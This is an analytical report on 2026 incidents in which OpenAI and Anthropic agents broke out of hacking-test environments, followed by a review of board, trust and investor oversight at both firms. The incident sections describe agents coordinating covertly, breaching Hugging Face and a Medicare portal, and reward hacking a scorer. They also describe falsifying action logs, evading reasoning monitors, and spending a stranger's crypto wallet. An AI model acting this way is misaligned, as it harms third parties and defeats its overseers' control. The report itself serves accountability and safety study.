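Developers measure a model's hacking ability to decide what protection it needs before release. In a common test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag". Developers often run these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in the customer versions. With the filters on, a low score might only show that they worked, and the developer would learn little about what a thief could do with the model without them.

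The test environment then has to prevent any harm. Isolation should guarantee that the model affects only machines set aside for the test. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard, meant to alert someone in time to stop the run if isolation fails.

Complete isolation is difficult because agents need tools. OpenAI's agents, for example, had to install software packages, so the company gave them controlled access to an internal service that supplied the packages. Agents may be able to escape through any such connection, and these tests use models that are good at finding ways out. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

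METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That spring, it warned that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest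 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on a few other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

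Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation on July 19, and staff connected the two cases the next day. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

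In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert but gave the company too much credit, since Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited anonymous sources who said OpenAI had not noticed until well after the threat was contained. Dates in OpenAI's later technical report support their account.

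The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat instead.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If cheating scores well, training strengthens that too, a problem called reward hacking. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the hacking tests.

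The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they kept trying to get around a stricter check that they had read about and that OpenAI had not implemented.

Some agents refused to take part. Others wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined anyway.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The research model's agents had shown similar behaviour for weeks. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and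 restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

These decisions are harder to excuse than the sandbox's failure. No company can guard perfectly against unknown flaws, but OpenAI's staff had watched agents break the environment's rules and then ran more of the same tests. In July the company treated the compromise as a security incident and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know that agents had improvised a way to exchange messages, and the company did not yet understand what the episode meant for containment and alignment. OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

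OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but had not used them on these tests. It wrote in late August that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had revised that system since July with the incident in mind, so the earlier version might not have done as well. OpenAI also found that, in one test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That is reassuring for ordinary customers, but it also shows how much protection OpenAI had removed for the tests.

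After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. Under its new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

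METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as of July. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra-class models used tools at all.

OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that chains of thought are becoming less reliable, and wider monitoring will help less if this continues. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that advanced models can manipulate what they write in their chains of thought, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning.

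### What METR could check at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. OpenAI had first said that the models carried out the attack because they wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it.

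They also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but larger-scale falsification would be very serious because investigators and monitors both rely on these records.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis contained errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under review. The investigators noticed no lies in it, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

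OpenAI set the scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* and could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report argued that no other industry would call this independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the findings. The investigators acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their conclusions.

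The objection is a good reason to give a regulator a right of access, but the findings still have value. The report contains details that embarrass OpenAI, and the company supplied more data when the investigators said their first sets were incomplete. A bigger limitation is the report's narrow scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the response. As a result, nobody has published an independent account of why OpenAI missed the warnings.

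### The Medicare portal and the 19 published cases

On June 19, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

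Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that a minister released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

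The Australian government was responsible for some of those nine days, but OpenAI had already waited at least 29. OpenAI could probably have avoided some of the later delay too by calling the government's cybersecurity officials directly. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

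By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The earliest dated from January and the latest from October 6. The cases involved several kinds of unauthorised behaviour, and not all were break-ins.

OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases critical. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, an agent looking up public data gained access to an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third case, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it. Its written reasoning included a question about whether this was permitted, followed by the conclusion that the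 funds were "effectively abandoned".

The hospital case is also evidence of how bad behaviour can survive training. Another AI model graded the agent's work and marked some answers correct despite how the agent had obtained them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that when graders miss successful cheating, they make further cheating more likely. OpenAI's finding about the research model supports his argument. The company says it has since improved its graders and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. But in the October 6 case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

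### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all such tests that day, reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents by July 24. Staff found the fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The July review had relied on AI agents to search the files, and the agents had missed a set of runs with internet access.

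All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because the environments had been set up wrongly. Neither company noticed before July 23.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
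- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
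- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most harmful of the first three. In July it reported that the model had stolen information, and in a fuller account on September 9 it added that the model had also deleted records. Two of the three organisations Anthropic notified in July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic had trouble reaching the third.

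In both the January case and the attack on Hugging Face, the agents lacked a good way to give up. A test designer could reduce this risk by letting a model report that a task is broken and giving it credit when it is right. OpenAI has begun training models to make such reports.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

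The scale of the search is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of its accuracy. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4), assuming each catch is independent. Anthropic could test the search better by planting a few hundred realistic examples and counting how many it misses.

### How Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it often repeated this in its written reasoning. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself.

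By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Researchers had since restarted the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

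In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The original model had apparently interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to keep pursuing a task even if doing so could cause harm.

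The experiments also made the good news from July less reassuring. When researchers reran the internal model, it kept attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack had more effect on Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to proceed.

The two verdicts are compatible. The incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, as Anthropic still says, but a better-aligned model would have stopped when it found an opening. The second verdict matters more for the future because a company can quickly repair one faulty environment, but a model that keeps going when it finds an opening may do so again wherever another safeguard fails.

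Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later recreation of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

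Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as fake. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to a wider range of transcripts and to staff who could share confidential information. That arrangement is broader than the six-day visit to OpenAI. The September verdict came before METR's investigation and was based on Anthropic's own analysis.

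### Access through a vendor, and a test by the British government

Earlier, in April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Like the test incidents in which models got out, this unauthorised access depended on security at another company. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

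In July, Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* attributed 17 unauthorised actions to the model. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute reported no resulting harm. The model had internet access, so it did not have to escape. The institute found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiments and makes it harder to attribute the model's conduct to a mistaken belief that everything was simulated.

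### How quickly the companies told people

The table counts days from the event itself. Anthropic gave only the month for its earliest incidents, so those figures are ranges.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who detected it | Victim told after | Public told after | First explanation | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | 9 days | 10 days | Models wanted the test's solutions | They mainly wanted to deceive the scorer; OpenAI had missed warnings since May |
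| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | 83 days | About 97 days | No evidence of access to patient records | None known |
| Anthropic: first three | April onwards | Anthropic, July 24 | 88–117 days for the earliest | 91–120 days for the earliest | Mainly an operational failure | Misaligned behaviour; one model had also deleted records |
| Anthropic: fourth | January | Anthropic, August | No date given | 221–251 days | No more severe than the others | None known |

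Anthropic looks slow by this measure, mainly because it took a long time to find the incidents. Once it had identified the first three, it notified the organisations in three days and the public in six. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day staff made the connection, but in the Medicare case it took at least 29 days to tell the agency and about 43 to tell the public. Victims need both early detection and prompt notice because stolen credentials can be used until someone changes them.

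OpenAI's agents broke through the isolation around them and worked together. Anthropic's agents used a connection that should not have been open, and Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated or tried to hide. OpenAI's case was therefore the more serious failure of control. Anthropic's agents showed less ability to escape, but the company's staff and partner had not checked whether the environment was sealed.

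### Whether one disclosure led to another

Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It published incidents that two of the victims had not noticed, and that it could probably have kept quiet for some time. It also urged other developers to do similar reviews.

OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, reported it to law enforcement and found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but this sequence of events began with Hugging Face having good enough security to catch the intruders.

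There is little sign that Anthropic's openness prompted OpenAI's later disclosures, since OpenAI was already reviewing other activity by its models on July 28, two days before Anthropic published. Pressure from outsiders seems to have mattered more. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. On September 17, it published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

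A company that writes its own disclosure framework still decides which incidents qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European code with firmer deadlines. Under the code, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. But those reports go to regulators, not the public, and an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages might not qualify as a serious breach or serious harm.

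## Boards, trusts and investors: who can overrule management

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which incidents to disclose and which models to release. A non-profit foundation at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic are supposed to be able to overrule management. OpenAI's board tried to do so once, in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within days.

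### Three meanings of independence

People who call these companies independent may mean any of three things:

- **No parent company.** No larger group owns the developer or can give it orders.
- **Financial self-reliance.** The developer can pay for its work and obtain computing power without leaning on a few outside partners.
- **Independent oversight.** Some body can refuse what management wants, and the refusal holds.

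OpenAI and Anthropic are "standalone" only in the sense that neither has a parent company. Neither is financially self-reliant, and it is uncertain how far either has independent oversight. A company without a parent can lack both. If a start-up's founders hold all the votes and it rents every chip from one cloud provider, the provider could cripple it by ending the contract, and nobody could stop the founders from releasing a dangerous model.

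### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was very powerful. It governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

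More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for Sam Altman's dismissal. Many staff had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, and according to the letter, the company had assured the signatories that there were places for everyone.

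The employees' threat to quit and Microsoft's offer to hire them were much stronger together. If Microsoft had not offered jobs, hundreds of people would have had to look for work separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft would have gained only two executives if the staff had not been willing to follow them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so a team that moved there could have continued much the same work. Investors lobbied for Altman's return, but they had no votes and could not have forced it alone.

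The directors kept their legal power and could have refused to give way, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

However, the episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had pointed to a specific test result that management wanted to ignore. Still, any later board knows that it needs a good part of the staff on its side. The defeat also hurt safety research, if the anonymous sources are right that the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse afterwards.

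### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares. It also has a warrant for more if the share price rises over tenfold after 15 years. The foundation alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

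The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.
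- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business, but may attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These arrangements improve on those of 2023. The committee can stop a particular product without having to dismiss the chief executive. State officials can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings, whereas in 2023 the board had no outside authority to appeal to when staff and investors turned against it.

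The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the business, so the others would largely be overseeing themselves. Even the two separate directors that the conditions require would be a small minority. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a delay that hurts the company reduces what the foundation can give away.

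No public record appears to show the committee ordering a halt. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the head of safety, an employee, explained the decision. The company has not said what the committee knew about the warnings that staff missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How Anthropic's trust is meant to work

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company a growing say over its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a body of experts who would eventually elect most of the directors. The three worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside counsel.

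The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust owns a special share that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove certain directors.

The trust's power over any one decision is therefore indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's listing documents explicitly deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That could work for a dispute lasting months, but it is badly suited to a model that is days from release, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was when safety staff raised their concerns about biological weapons.

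According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's charter before the listing required it to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### The majority that arrived late

In May 2025 Obsolete reported that Anthropic's trust appeared to have missed a deadline for appointing a majority of the company's board. A year earlier, Time magazine had written, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when Obsolete published its article.

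Later announcements support the claim. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, about 17 months after the reported date, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May.

| Date | Directors chosen by the trust | Other directors |
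|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Early 2026, after Chris Liddell joined | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026, after Narasimhan joined | 4 | 3 |
| Late May to late October 2026 | 3 | 3 |

It is less clear whether the trustees or Anthropic were at fault. The trustees were slow if they had the right to fill the seats in November 2024 and left them empty, but Anthropic was late if it had not yet given them that right. Either way, outsiders who had read that the trust would soon control the board were wrong about who controlled it, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

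An empty board seat matters because it can allow a tied vote. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. If the directors had split three to three over a release, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors now

In late October 2026, Anthropic's board consisted of Daniela Amodei, its chair and the company's president; Dario Amodei; the investor Yasmin Razavi; and the trust's three appointees, Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee.

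Since the listing, the seven co-founders have held 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a company they own together. This lets them choose three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat among those four, or its decision to remove that director without cause, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The company's employees then decide by vote. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders would each be sure of three seats, and employees would decide who held the seventh. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

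Daniela Amodei, a senior manager at Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent of management, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board seats. The exemption allows her to help decide whether to contest one of the trust's choices.

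One argument for giving employees the deciding vote is that they know more about the models than most trustees do. Many at Anthropic also publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning. But employees own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board.

The trust had four members at the time of the listing: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth place had been vacant since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who may later work for the company is less independent than one who cannot, and a waiting period of a year or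 two would be an easy way to deal with the problem.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports his view, though trustees can take technical advice, and someone who has run a central bank has experience making unpopular decisions. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy improved the trustees' access to advice by requiring Anthropic to brief them regularly on risk. The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The policy still gives the trust no power to stop a release.

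Outsiders could not read the rules of Anthropic's trust until October 26, 2026, when the company filed its listing documents and published the trust agreement as one of 33 exhibits. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

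### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders have no ordinary voting rights. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Microsoft now holds stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though its OpenAI stake is much larger.

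These companies also sell Anthropic what it needs to operate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic has agreed to pay whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The Amazon commitment is about six times the $18 billion Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion over many years.

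As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business. Altman said soon afterwards that the company's computing commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI still has to find much of that money, and it has postponed its stock market listing to 2027.

Suppliers can influence Anthropic without having a vote. Zinner describes contract terms that govern when Anthropic can draw on its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on its chips. For example, the chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent, at 9% interest, or 13% for debt issued during a breach. Zinner also notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

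### From capital needs to release dates

Critics often argue that outside money makes developers less safe. The argument has four links, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models require enormous spending commitments | Anthropic's prospectus and contracts | Document |
| The commitments require fast revenue growth | Anthropic's own warning to investors; funding that Google can tie to revenue targets | Company admission and document |
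| The need for revenue makes managers hurry releases | Staff complaints about product pressure | Named testimony and anonymous reports |
| Hurried releases weaken safeguards | The single week of tests for GPT-4o | Anonymous reports, confirmed in part by a member of the team |

Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," in a passage quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, its revenue would not quite cover these payments, even before staff costs. Most of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice.

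Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on its sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The target figures are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would meet them easily or only by releasing new models on schedule.

The evidence is weakest for the next link, between revenue and release dates. Jan Leike complained of "shiny products", a tester of o3 blamed demand for the product, and Coxon spoke of pressure to race. None of them described an investor asking for an earlier release or a manager citing a revenue target. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o in 2024, before it signed the largest of these contracts. The contracts of 2025 and 2026 therefore cannot have been the cause, although the need to raise money may already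 have mattered.

Competition explains much of the same behaviour. Anthropic blamed competitors, not its investors, when it removed its promise to pause. Mowshowitz reads its listing documents as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company with no debts could believe that and hurry just as much. Competition and financial pressure are hard to separate because a developer that falls behind also loses the customers who pay for its chips.

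A cloud provider that is guaranteed a minimum payment regardless of use has little to gain from an earlier release, as long as Anthropic can pay. The provider has more to gain as a shareholder and as a seller of Anthropic's models. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

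### Whether rich investors can buy time

Money might also make a developer safer, because a company with a year's cash can postpone a release. That may not be possible for a company that needs more money to pay its staff next month.

Anthropic is now in a comfortable financial position. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The total, nearly $250 billion, is about three and a half times the commitments falling due within the year. Delaying a new model by six weeks would not stop all revenue, but even if it did, Anthropic would lose about $7.8 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 3% of that total.

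Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after the listing, and its shares rose. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while still preparing to sell shares. Neither case fits the simple view that investors punish caution.

Investors' cash can fund a delay only if management wants one, and it gives Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation no extra power to demand one. Most of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due later, and the company made them expecting rapid growth. A six-week delay would barely affect that growth, but a two-year delay might leave Anthropic paying for data centres it could not fill. Investors can probably fund a delay of months. Some researchers think safe development needs many years, and these contracts would make a delay that long very expensive.

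### What outsiders cannot see

These bodies may have power over management even though there has been no public refusal. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a proposal may never make it. Trustees may also have won changes in private, possibly including the trust's extra powers in version 3.2.

An empty public record doesn't show whether a board is strong or weak. The companies could help by publishing how often these bodies asked for more testing or an outside review, and how often a decision changed as a result. They could do so without naming the model or revealing anything useful to a competitor.

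Once Anthropic is listed, US securities rules will require it to report when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, and to describe the disagreement. This requirement does not cover trustees, who are not directors, and it will not apply to OpenAI until its shares are publicly traded.

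## Comparison with companies that also own clouds and consumer products

If the need to sell each new model causes lapses, companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon should have fewer, because they can fund AI with profits from other businesses. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is harder to classify. It is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, but when some of its best-known lapses happened in 2025, it was a separate company that owned the social network X.

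Two studies have graded many of these developers against the same criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in both, though neither study was designed to test whether owning clouds and consumer products explained the rankings.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

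| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (plans for AI that people might lose control of) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
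| **Overall score** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Google is close behind OpenAI, with the same grade in three areas and a grade one step lower in the other three. Anthropic's biggest lead over Google is in governance, where the experts looked at each company's legal structure and whistleblower protections. The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

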